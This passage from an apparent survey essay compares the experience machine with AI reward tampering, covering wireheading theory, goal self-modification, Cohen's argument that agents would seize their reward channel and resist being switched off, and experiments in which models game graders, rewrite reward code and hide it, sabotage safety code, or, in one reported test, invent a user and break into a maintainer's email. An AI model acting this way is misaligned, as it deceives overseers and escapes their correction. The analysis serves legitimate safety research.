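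The model has to use the agent's record of its own actions, because a robot with only its camera images could not tell a clean floor from a picture of one.

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the agent observes a switch that keeps its position for four steps and is then reset at random. At each step, the agent bets on the switch's next position. If it keeps watching, it can predict three steps out of four and has to guess the other, so its average score is (3 × 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. It can also replace its observations with ones it makes up, but then it loses track of the switch and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves them alone. If the designer had scored its bets against its observations instead of the switch's actual position, the agent could have made up an observation to match every bet and scored 1.

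In the other example, the agent has to match a variable that it never observes and must infer from two that it can see. The pattern linking them breaks at random about once in a hundred steps, so an agent that stops looking soon loses track of the hidden variable. Hibbard thinks these examples illustrate a general reason why such agents keep observing, which is that they can act on the world better when they estimate its state more accurately. But he proves the result only for his examples, and he notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had already learned the rules would no longer need its observations. It would neither gain nor lose anything by faking them.

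### One choice under two goals

Suppose the robot can either spend the evening cleaning, which works with probability 0.8, or tape a picture over the camera, which always makes the camera show a clean floor but cleans nothing. Assume the camera is accurate when uncovered.

| Action | Input-based goal: the camera shows a clean floor | World-based goal: the floor is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.8 |
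| Tape up the picture | 1 | 0 |

The robot with the input-based goal tapes up the picture, while the one with the world-based goal cleans, even if both have the same camera, the same model of the room and the same correct prediction of what the tape will do.

A robot with a world-based goal can still tape up the picture if it misunderstands what doing so achieves. Let *q* be the probability it gives to the floor being clean if it tapes up the picture. Taping is then worth *q* to it, so it tapes if *q* exceeds 0.8. At *q* = 0.1 it cleans. At *q* = 0.9, perhaps because it has confused the picture with a signal that summons another cleaner, it tapes up the picture. It does this because it mistakenly expects a clean floor, not because it has chosen to be deceived.

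In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) treats such mistakes as a separate and simpler kind of failure. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair, but nobody would conclude that he wanted to be shot. Better information would correct the mistaken robot but not the robot with the input-based goal, which already has all the information it needs.

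The robot's choice depends on the value of *q* it holds when it chooses. Suppose the tape also erased the robot's memory of having used it, so that the robot would later be certain the floor was clean. A robot with a world-based goal would still refuse, because at the time of choosing it predicts that the floor will be dirty and its later belief will be false. Likewise, forgetting the machine would not make Nozick's offer more attractive to someone who wants real friends.

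### Which goals judge the future

An agent with a world-based goal might still be able to get a perfect score by changing the goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine a chess-playing agent that submits its moves as text. It finds a bug that lets it submit a command that resets its utility function to always return 1. Whether it sends the command depends on whether it judges the results by its present utility function or the new one, and on whether it foresees that the change will alter its later behaviour.

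The paper distinguishes three kinds of agent accordingly. We can illustrate them by imagining that the cleaning robot could rewrite its goal so that every outcome scores 1. It would then have no reason to clean.

| Agent | What it expects to do after the rewrite | Goal that scores the result | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Nothing useful | The new one | 0.8 | 1 |
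| Ignorant | Go on cleaning | The present one | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Realistic | Nothing useful | The present one | 0.8 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might do the same for no reason. Only the realistic agent, which anticipates the effects of self-modification and judges them by its current utility function, has a reason not to. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the power to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent does both. Hibbard had already proved that such an agent has a best strategy that leaves its goals alone, provided that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues' 2016 result is stronger because it covers every best strategy and needs no rule for breaking ties. It also allows useful changes, such as rewriting code to run faster, as long as the agent's behavior stays essentially the same.

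The name "hedonistic" is slightly unfair, because a prudential hedonist judges every future by one fixed standard, how pleasant it is, and would not think a person better off merely for having come to approve of everything.

People can also judge a prospect by the desires they have now or by those they would have later. Hibbard explains in his 2013 note that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he foresees that he would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife, which he values now. Smart similarly observed of the electrode operator that a person can be annoyed today to hear that he will be perfectly contented tomorrow. Someone offered the experience machine knows that she would have no complaint once inside, but this gives her no reason to enter if she judges by her present desire for real company.

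This explains how a clear-headed person could refuse the machine, but it doesn't show that she has chosen well for herself. People often welcome changes in what they care about. A couple may have a child knowing that they will stop caring about things they now enjoy, and a teenager who protected all his present desires from change would be making a mistake. A prudential hedonist can add that forty blissful years would be good for her whatever she wanted beforehand. The case for present evaluation in artificial agents is different because it concerns whether an agent keeps doing what its designers built it to do. Even there, present evaluation has a drawback, because an agent that protects its goals will protect bad ones too.

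### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

Reward tampering means changing the process that produces a reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to measure. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds. An agent tampers with the reward *function* if it improperly changes the program that turns information into a score, or the human feedback that trains the program. A cleaning robot could do this by editing the code that scores its camera images. An agent tampers with the function's *inputs* if it leaves the program unchanged but gives it false information, which the robot could do by taping a picture in front of its camera.

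Their human and animal examples divide in the same way. They class pleasure-giving drugs and the electrodes in Olds and Milner's rats as tampering with the function, and virtual reality as tampering with the inputs. On this division, Smart's electrode operator belongs in the first group because he stimulates his pleasure directly, while Nozick's user belongs mostly in the second because her pleasure comes from false appearances.

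The paper's first design aims to remove the incentive to tamper with the reward function. It applies the rule of present evaluation by scoring predicted futures with the current reward function. The paper compares two versions of this design on a grid where the designers want an agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user standing on the grid will correct this if the agent passes by, and other squares let the agent change the rewards itself. An ordinary reward-maximizer changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The first version of the new design foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The second version plans as if its reward function would never change, so it neither avoids the user nor alters the rewards. The user corrects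 its reward function, and it gathers diamonds.

The second version is much like the ignorant agent of 2016, whose indifference looked like a defect at the time. An agent that is indifferent to changes in its goal will not guard the goal against accidents or against its designers. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the versions depends on whether it matters more to prevent accidental changes or to let designers make deliberate ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this literature that an agent treats the people who set and enforce its goals as one more part of the environment to shape. That conclusion fits the first version, which has a reason to keep away from the user, but not the second.

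Two further designs let an agent plan for corrections without resisting them. In the first, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it, so on the grid it goes to the user as soon as possible. In the second, the agent pursues whatever reward function would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. Neither agent has a reason to bias what it learns, but both may still have a reason to learn more, and the paper mentions an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

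None of these designs need prevent tampering with the inputs. A robot whose unaltered program marks camera images will give full marks to a picture of a clean floor, today and in every future it considers. The paper offers two remedies for this:

- **Rewards based on the whole history.** The reward function examines everything the agent has done and observed, so it can withhold reward from a robot that taped up a picture. Such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, since it could simply reward that policy and nothing else. But a designer who already knew the right policy could program it directly.
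- **Rewards based on the agent's beliefs.** This is Hibbard's idea. The reward function receives the agent's estimate of the state of the world in place of the raw image, and the robot's own estimate is that the floor is dirty.

The second remedy works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose a robot stores 90% confidence in a clean floor as the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1), and after further training stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then reward it for believing that the floor is dirty. An agent might also find some other belief that the function misinterprets as confidence in a clean floor, and could then get the reward without deceiving itself or cleaning anything.

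A designer can combine belief-based rewards with the version of present evaluation that ignores future changes. Everitt and colleagues argue that the resulting agent has no incentive for either kind of tampering, but they make several assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could inspect the reward function, this assumption would fail, and the agent might rewrite the function to convince them that it would cooperate.

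### The stamp collector

In his fable *The Stamp Collector* (2015), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares defends the view that an agent can have goals about the world. Some people doubt this because an agent has only its sensors and the model it builds from them to work with, so it may seem that it must really be pursuing some quantity in its own head. In the fable, some naive philosophers reason this way about a robot that always takes whichever option leads to its having the most stamps. When they discover that a computer controls the robot, they decide that it cannot be after stamps, because stamps are outside its head, and conclude that it is maximizing a stamp counter in its memory.

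Soares replies that the robot's program has no more direct access to the counter than to the stamps. Both are physical things that it can affect. If the program's lack of "true" access prevented the robot from pursuing stamps, it would also prevent the robot from pursuing a high number in a memory register. The simpler account is that the robot internally predicts how many stamps each action would bring and takes the action with the highest prediction.

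Offering the robot a choice also tests the two accounts against each other. If it can have either one stamp, or no stamps and an increase of ten in its counter, it takes the stamp. It still takes the stamp when the alternative is setting the counter to its maximum. The philosophers defend their theory by supposing that refusing must give the robot an inner satisfaction greater than anything it was offered. Soares thinks people reason the same way when they say that a mother who jumps in front of a car to save her child must have done it for the pleasure of choosing to.

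The fable refutes the claim that an agent can *only* want its counter to rise. It leaves open that some agents want this, and Soares accepts that somebody could build a robot that did. The fable is also less effective against psychological hedonism than he suggests, because the philosophers in it infer the hidden satisfaction from the choice itself, whereas a present-pleasure hedonist could measure people's feelings before they choose.

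The best reply is that the robot does score its model, but the quantity labelled "stamps" in that model may not stand for stamps. If the robot learned about stamps through a sensor in its inventory, then more stamps and a higher sensor reading have always gone together, and the quantity could be tracking either. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* separates an agent's observations from its internal states and from the states of its environment. The counter is an internal state and the sensor reading is an observation, so the test with the counter does not settle the question. The robot could be indifferent to the counter and still pursue the reading. To find out, someone would have to offer it a choice between one real stamp and ten forgeries that it knows are forgeries but that its sensor will count. World-based goals are still possible, but an observer can easily mistake an input-based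 goal for one.

### Specifying the goal and getting a system to learn it

Hibbard's agent learns its model of the world, so its designer cannot know in advance what the model will contain. The designer has to write a description that the agent will later match to its model. Hibbard's example is a utility function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must find matches in its model for "John Smith" and for his health, and there may be none or several. Hibbard expects designers to manage this for agents that act in the physical world, and leaves the matching to other research. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* expresses less confidence that they can, because a goal such as making humans happy is vague and the agent may store its model in a neural network that its designers cannot read.

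That paper draws its own comparison with Nozick, noting that a reward-maximizing agent would enter the experience machine, while an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not. An appendix qualifies the second claim. An agent's sensors are part of the world, so "the reward sensor reports 1" also describes a state of the world. An agent with that goal would tamper immediately, even if its model of the world were perfect. The goal has to concern the right part of the world, such as the chessboard or the floor.

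Designers who cannot write such a goal down might let the agent learn it from rewards, but this can bring back the delusion box in another form. Suppose a chess-playing agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth +1, while a neutral result is worth 0 either way. On its present beliefs, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it should avoid losing. But if it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, it will then believe that losing was worth +1. An agent that judges the result by that later belief expects a score of 1, so it loses deliberately. Like the hedonistic agent, it judges outcomes by a future standard that it controls.

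The paper's solution is to allow an action only if the agent expects to see rewards afterwards with the probabilities that its current beliefs about the goal imply. This rule forbids rigging the sensor, which makes a reward of 1 certain when those beliefs gave it a probability of only 1/3. The paper compares this to looking in the fridge for milk while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It doesn't resolve the more basic difficulty that every reward the agent could receive fits the hypothesis that the goal is simply to have a high reported reward.

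Let *w* be the probability the cleaning robot gives to its goal being a reported success, with the rest on a clean floor. Cleaning is worth 0.8 under either goal. Taping up the picture is worth 1 if the goal is a reported success and 0 if it is a clean floor, so its expected value is *w*, and the robot tapes up the picture when *w* exceeds 0.8. Accurate rewards cannot lower *w*, because both hypotheses predict them equally well. An inaccurate reward, such as one for a floor the robot knows is dirty, raises *w*. The designers therefore have to make *w* small from the start, and the paper suggests that it might be small enough in practice. Nobody has shown how to guarantee a small *w* in a system that acquires its goals in training.

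All of these results also concern agents that find the best strategy for their goal, which trained systems may not do. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, agents that could reset their own simulated needs solved their main task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without that option, even though solving it would still have given them more reward.

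## What human refusals suggest about agents trained by reward

Ring and Orseau wrote their agents' utility functions, and so did Hibbard. An engineer who trains a neural network by reward writes only the rule that produces the reward, and whatever the network ends up pursuing comes out of the training. People offer a natural comparison, because their brains also learn partly from reward, yet most of them say they would refuse a lifetime of rewarding experience cut off from the world. This suggests an argument by analogy:

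1. Reward signals in the brain drive part of human learning.
2. Most people would still decline the signal without the outcome that usually comes with it.
3. Training by reward shapes artificial agents in a similar way.
4. So an agent trained by reward may come to care about outcomes, and not only about reward.

The argument is about what motivates people and what agents will do. It doesn't assume that contact with reality is good for anyone, so a prudential hedonist can accept all of it. Its conclusion is also modest. A single learner that cares about outcomes would refute the claim that training by reward *must* produce an agent that wants reward, but predicting what such training usually produces would take much more evidence.

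### What people decline

The word "part" makes the first premise safe. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, thinks the other part matters more. People feel romantic attraction before any romantic experience could have rewarded it, so evolution must have built in some desires directly. Cohen suspects that it also built in a preference for the real world over daydreams. If he is right, an artificial agent without that inheritance has no reason to share the preference. Silverstein's account supports the analogy better, because he thinks people learn to want reality by suffering when they are deceived, and an agent could learn that too. Both accounts may be partly true.

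Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, gives a clear example of the second premise in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock told him that pills would one day replace the joy of scientific discovery and be so much more fun that real research could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. He would also refuse to enter a simulated world full of mindless companions, even if a pill could make him forget that he had done so.

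Yudkowsky does not think that discoveries matter apart from anyone's experience. He would place no value on a screensaver that made beautiful pictures nobody ever saw. For full value, he wants both a real discovery and a person who enjoys it. He adds that happiness can be one result of an action, and even one of its aims, without being the only reason for it. He was writing about what people should value, not about how machines learn, but his refusal is the kind of behaviour the analogy relies on, because he understands the offer, expects to enjoy it and still turns it down.

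People do not always refuse the signal, though. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who defends a version of the analogy, guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. That seems right for anyone who isn't very hungry, but few parents would make the same choice about their child.

Nearly everyone who refuses the machine has never been on it. Olds and Milner's rats had felt the brain stimulation, and they ignored food to get more. Many people who would turn down a first dose of heroin would find it very hard to stop after a hundred. So the second premise is much safer if we limit it to people who have not yet experienced the reward signal on its own, and the conclusion then covers only agents that have not yet tampered with their reward.

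### How reward changes a network

Turner set out his view in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He was writing about policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms. In the simplest of them, the network takes an action and the algorithm then changes the network's adjustable numbers, *θ*, by

Δ*θ* = *α* × *R* × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*),

where *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability the network gave to action *a* in situation *s*, *R* is the reward that followed and *α* sets the size of the step. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change that would make the action more likely. A larger reward therefore strengthens the action more. But *R* is only a multiplier in the engineer's formula, and the network can improve without representing it at all. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds like something pleasant, with "cognition-updater".

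Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Its network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so each press strengthens whatever computations led it to pick the rubbish up. Later, the robot becomes capable enough to understand the button and predict that if it pressed it, it would become more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to tidy. If training has left it aiming for a tidy room, it has a reason not to press the button. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent reasons in the same way, judging a change of goals by the goals it has now. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope points out that the robot might still want control of the button so that nobody else can change its goals.

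The algorithm can strengthen only what the network does. Suppose the cleaning robot tapes a picture over its lens about once in a million evenings, and its engineers train it for 10,000 evenings. The chance that it ever tries the tape is then about 1%. Training directly strengthens taping only if the robot tries it, in which case it receives a reward of 1, compared with an average of 0.8 for cleaning, and becomes more likely to try again. Some theorems show that certain algorithms always find the policy with the most reward, but Turner replies that they assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive; a person who had to try everything once, for example, would have to try cocaine.

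A critic can object that training selects networks that get a lot of reward, so it should select the ones that want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably goes with reward. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, the same training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. Evolution likewise selected for spreading genes and produced animals that want food and sex. This is a good answer but not a very reassuring one, because a robot that ends up seeking red things cares about something in the world, but not what anyone wanted it to care about.

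Turner's view conflicts with a common way of describing reinforcement learning. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists among the field's dogmas the "reward hypothesis", that all goals can be well thought of as maximizing a reward signal. One could accept this hypothesis as a way to specify what a designer wants and still agree with Turner that the trained network need not have reward as its goal. Turner also accepts that some agents do maximize reward, such as AIXI, which is designed to do so.

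In 2025, Turner withdrew part of his case. He had argued that an agent was unlikely to start out thinking about reward, because it would learn about reward only late in training, after its other goals had formed. Children, for example, come to value their friends long before they hear about dopamine. But a language model reads a vast amount of text before it is trained by reward, and some of that text describes AI systems that seek reward. It can therefore think about reward from the start of reward training, which may strengthen those thoughts. This difference from children weakens the third premise for the AI systems that matter most at present. Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce an agent that primarily seeks reward.

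### An agent that investigates its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a much more worrying conclusion about very capable agents. They argue that an agent that learns its goal from observation "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send it a large reward because something in the world pleased them, it may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

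Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using an imaginary magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a *distal* model, in which the reward is the number on the box, or a *proximal* model, in which it is the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always matched, so both models fit the agent's history.

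Suppose the agent tests the two models by holding a paper marked "1" in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, the number on the box, and the proximal model predicts a reward of 1, the number the camera sees. The reward is 1, so the agent drops the distal model. Its best plan is now to keep a high number in front of the camera and stop anyone from interfering, including the people who would switch it off.

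Whether the agent should run the test depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it gives the proximal model a probability of only 1%, honest work earns a reward of 0.8 per step, and testing means giving up one step's reward. If the proximal model is true, covering the camera earns an extra 0.2 per step. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 for each future step, so the test is worthwhile if the agent plans for more than 400 steps. It isn't worthwhile for an agent that considers only the next five rewards, but one that plans for a million steps should test almost at once.

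The argument rests on six assumptions, and Cohen himself says where several of them fail.

| Assumption about the agent | Why Cohen finds it likely | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | In an unfamiliar video game, a player has to work out what earns points | The agent already has goals and does not look to reward for them |
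| It plans rationally and knows when information is worth its cost | Ordinary progress should produce such agents | Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that does not plan this way |
| It is not heavily biased towards the distal model from the start | An agent that works in the world has to understand cameras and computers anyway | For a chess program, "winning brings reward" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth |
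| It can test the two models cheaply | A brilliant agent with many options will find a cheap test | The agent cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would secure its reward | An agent that can do many things can probably find a way to gain power | The agent and its operator work in a sealed room, and it cares only about reward received there |
| It can beat the people who try to stop it | A much better player wins if winning is possible | The agent is not much more capable than people, who would switch it off |

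One of the interviewers asked whether designers could cover the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards did not count. Cohen replied that they would need a signal, such as a button, to tell it so. The agent could then adopt the theory that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. This theory is slightly more complicated than the old one. Cohen thinks it might be possible to make such a theory so complicated that the agent never considers it, but nobody has shown how.

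Turner objects to the first assumption. Cohen doubts that an agent could collect reward far better than any person without trying to. An agent given a new video game every day must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and it can interfere with whatever it observes.

But an agent can treat a number as evidence of success without treating it as success itself. Someone learning a new game watches the score, but she would not think she had won if she stuck a piece of paper with a higher score on the screen. Cohen's agent can use the paper test to learn what causes its reward, but not whether to want reward. An agent aiming at a better world could note the result and take the paper down. Cohen's argument is convincing for an agent whose reward ultimately determines what its goal is, but he has not shown that training would produce such an agent.

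Turner has not shown that it wouldn't, either. Suppose engineers train one network on thousands of tasks. Tidying computations earn reward only in the tidying tasks, but "find out what is being rewarded here and do that" earns reward in all of them. Turner concedes that broad training might therefore strengthen thoughts about reward, though he adds that it strengthens doing the tasks just as much. This is a serious worry because engineers now train language models on a very wide range of tasks.

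Cohen also rejects the comparison with evolution. People do not try to maximize their number of descendants, but he thinks this is because evolution is slow and can select only on what really happens. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have produced many men eager to donate. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate situations like the sperm bank, identify which policies would do badly in them and correct those policies in advance. If engineers train agents on imagined chances to tamper, and reward tampering whenever it raises the score, the agents will learn to tamper. Engineers could instead use the same imagined cases to penalize tampering, if they can recognize it.

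### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that in a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and nobody who wanted to stop them could.

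*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a worry that this training gives models an incentive to get a high score rather than to help people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub while working on an assigned challenge. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent invented a second user to argue that the code was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email.

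This is alarming, but as Field describes it, the agent lied and broke into an account to complete the challenge, so it was pursuing an outcome in the world rather than the reward signal. Turner separates two things that people call reward hacking. An agent may find an unintended way to do well at a task, or it may pursue the reward signal for its own sake. He thinks nearly all the reward hacking that researchers have seen is of the first kind. If so, the conclusion of the analogy could be true and Christiano could still be right to worry, since a model that aims at real outcomes can still pursue them by fraud.

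Turner has also said what would change his mind. He would count an agent as a reward optimizer if, after ordinary training, it chose more reward over a finished task in over 70% of clear choices between the two, across many kinds of task. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself, and it must not have been told to maximize reward. This test is close to asking Nozick's question of a machine, with the advantage that researchers can watch what it chooses.

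Better grading would help with either kind of reward hacking, at least for a time. According to the summary in *Paul Christiano* of an interview by Patel (2026), Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. He does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

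### What a bias predicts

Some people refuse the machine because they are attached to the life they have, which on Weijers's figures explains perhaps a quarter of refusals at most. Their refusals are weaker evidence that reality is good for anyone. Whether a disposition is reasonable matters less for predicting behaviour. As long as her habits don't change, a woman who refuses the machine out of habit will refuse it as reliably as one who loves the truth.

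Some survey respondents may also refuse the experience machine because they have families to look after or are squeamish about floating in a tank. A cleaning robot has no family and presumably no such squeamishness, so refusals of this kind give us no reason to expect a robot to refuse.

Trained agents may well have something like the human attachment to the familiar, because training strengthens what an agent has done before. But this attachment would favour honest work only in an agent that had worked honestly in the past. About half of the students De Brigard surveyed chose to stay on a machine when told that they had always lived on it. An agent used to tampered reward might similarly prefer to keep it. This is an inference from human surveys and from how reinforcement works, not a finding about trained agents.

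Suppose two robots have the values used earlier for people. Let *r* be the weight a robot gives to a floor that is really clean, *s* the extra weight it gives to whatever it is used to, and *h* the extra reward from the tape. For both robots *h* is 2. The first has *r* = 4 and *s* = 0, and the second has *r* = 1 and *s* = 3. Both give cleaning without the tape a total weight of 4, so both leave the tape alone, and an engineer watching them work could not tell them apart. Then someone tapes over both robots' lenses and leaves the tape on until they are used to it. The first robot removes the tape because *r* is 4 and *h* + *s* is 2, but the second keeps it because *r* is 1 and *h* + *s* is 5.

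Cohen's pessimistic agent would probably behave like the second robot. It considers every model of the world that fits its experience reasonably well, assumes for each plan that the worst of those models is true, and picks the plan that does best under that assumption. Cohen designed it this way to avoid drastic new actions, because some model will always predict that an untried action ends badly. This gives the agent a reason not to cover its camera for the first time. But if it has already covered the camera a thousand times and received full reward each time, the models that predicted disaster no longer fit its experience, and covering the camera is now the cautious choice.

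So an engineer who wants to know whether an agent cares about the floor should offer it the tape, and should also run it for a while with the lens already covered and full reward coming in, to see whether it uncovers the lens. If training continues during this second test, the algorithm will strengthen whatever the agent does while the tape is up, so she would do better to run the test on a copy that she does not intend to use.

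## What language models do when they can have the score without the result

Engineers often use automatic tests to score the programs that language models write, and models sometimes get the tests to pass without writing a program that works. Turner doubts that this sort of reward hacking shows a desire for reward itself, and researchers have begun to test whether it does.

### What would count as evidence

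A model might cheat for at least four reasons. It may have misunderstood what the engineer wanted. Training may have left it with a habit that happens to pass tests. Someone may have told it to get the highest score it could, in which case it is following instructions. Or it may be pursuing reward. We can try to tell these apart by changing one part of the situation at a time.

| Why the model cheats | What to change | What the model should then do |
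|---|---|---|
| It misunderstood the task | State the goal plainly | Stop cheating |
| It has a habit of cheating | Convince it that cheating no longer earns reward | Go on cheating |
| It is following an instruction to maximize the score | Remove the instruction | Stop cheating |
| It is pursuing reward | Convince it that cheating no longer earns reward | Stop cheating |

A model that stops cheating when cheating no longer earns reward might still be trying to help, if it assumes that the user wants whatever earns reward. So researchers also need the model to believe that the user wants one thing while the grader, the process that scores its work, rewards another. Even a model that then does what the grader rewards might be trying to protect its current goals, because it expects a low score to lead to retraining. To rule that out, researchers would have to convince it that its score no longer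 affected anything.

### Grids with two scores

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grids for testing agents. In some of them, the agent sees one reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the grids into text and tested four language models on them, each for 100 episodes of up to 50 moves. Because the models might have read about the grids, the prompts gave only the grid, the agent's symbol and the possible moves, and left out the purpose.

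One of the grids is close to a delusion box. The agent gets reward for tomatoes that look watered, and when it stands on a certain square, every tomato looks watered whether or not it is. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got a visible reward of 13.3 on this grid and a hidden score of 3.4. Çağatan and Zhao consider such gaps consistent with exploiting the false view. That may be right, but nobody had told the models that the tomatoes needed water, and a model maximizing visible reward could have got roughly 55.

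On another grid, the agent gets reward for entering arrow squares, and the designers want it to complete laps of a track. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares, which looks like typical reward hacking but earned less reward than completing laps would have. Its visible reward was 9.4, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track as intended and got 24.1.

A third grid has a shortcut that carries a penalty, which the agent sees only when a supervisor is present. An agent pursuing reward should take the long way when the supervisor is there and the shortcut otherwise. All four models preferred the shortcut in both cases, so they gave up reward when the supervisor was present. They scored better on the visible reward than on the hidden one, but they do not seem to have tracked the visible reward very closely.

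Çağatan and Zhao tested whether the models had simply misunderstood the task. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score on the track rose from −9.1 to 22.0. The Thinking version had scored 48.4 without that instruction, and they conclude that the missing instruction was not the main problem. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so misunderstanding accounted for a large part of the gap. The rest may be a difference in ability.

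A model can also look safe because of a misunderstanding. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score on a grid that tests whether agents resist interruption, because it mistook the interruption square for something to collect. It moved straight onto the square and, after the shutdown, concluded that it had collected it.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes got worse. They argue that a fairly competent model soon finds a strategy that gets reward, sticks to it and never tries the safer one, so training cannot reinforce the safer one. A model could do this out of habit, without wanting reward. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve the problem.

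### Models that mark their own work

Africa and Ting, whose proof was about an agent that can always manipulate its reward, also ran an experiment. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news stories. They trained each model in three ways. In the first, the reward came from an outside measure of the answer. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect its reward. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward.

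When Llama's grades of its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When the outside measure set the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Mistral was less extreme: it also gave itself inflated grades, but it got three-quarters of its arithmetic right.

The grades the models gave their own summaries exceeded the summaries' accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so control over the reward explains a difference of about 0.37. Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to overconfidence. Some of it may instead come from their measure of accuracy, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, because a good summary can share few of them.

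The experiment is good evidence that this way of training inflates grades, but it does not show that either model wanted reward. When high grades earn high reward, training strengthens the habit of giving high grades, and that habit is enough to explain the result. One way to test whether the models wanted reward would have been to convince them, after training, that low grades now earned it and see whether their grades fell.

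### Cheating that spreads

A model rewarded for cheating may learn more than particular tricks and start cheating in quite different situations. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested this at Anthropic in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it access, for the first time, to a mock-up of the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to hide this in seven of them. A model that had not trained on the cheating tasks never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

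A rate of 0.14% is very low, and much more capable models have since replaced the one tested. But the model did tamper with its reward, and the comparison suggests that the earlier tasks had taught it something more general than flattery.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) used real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to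 90%.

Both versions got high scores in the same way, so counting how often they cheated could not have shown which one had learned to cheat against its developers' wishes and which had learned to do something they allowed.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their test, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, sets the grader against other people a model might try to please.

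To change those beliefs, they generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents describe a world in which, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. The researchers trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. Both copies then wrote code in response to prompts that said nothing about anyone's preferences. If *R* is the share of programs that mostly use double quotation marks, the test measures

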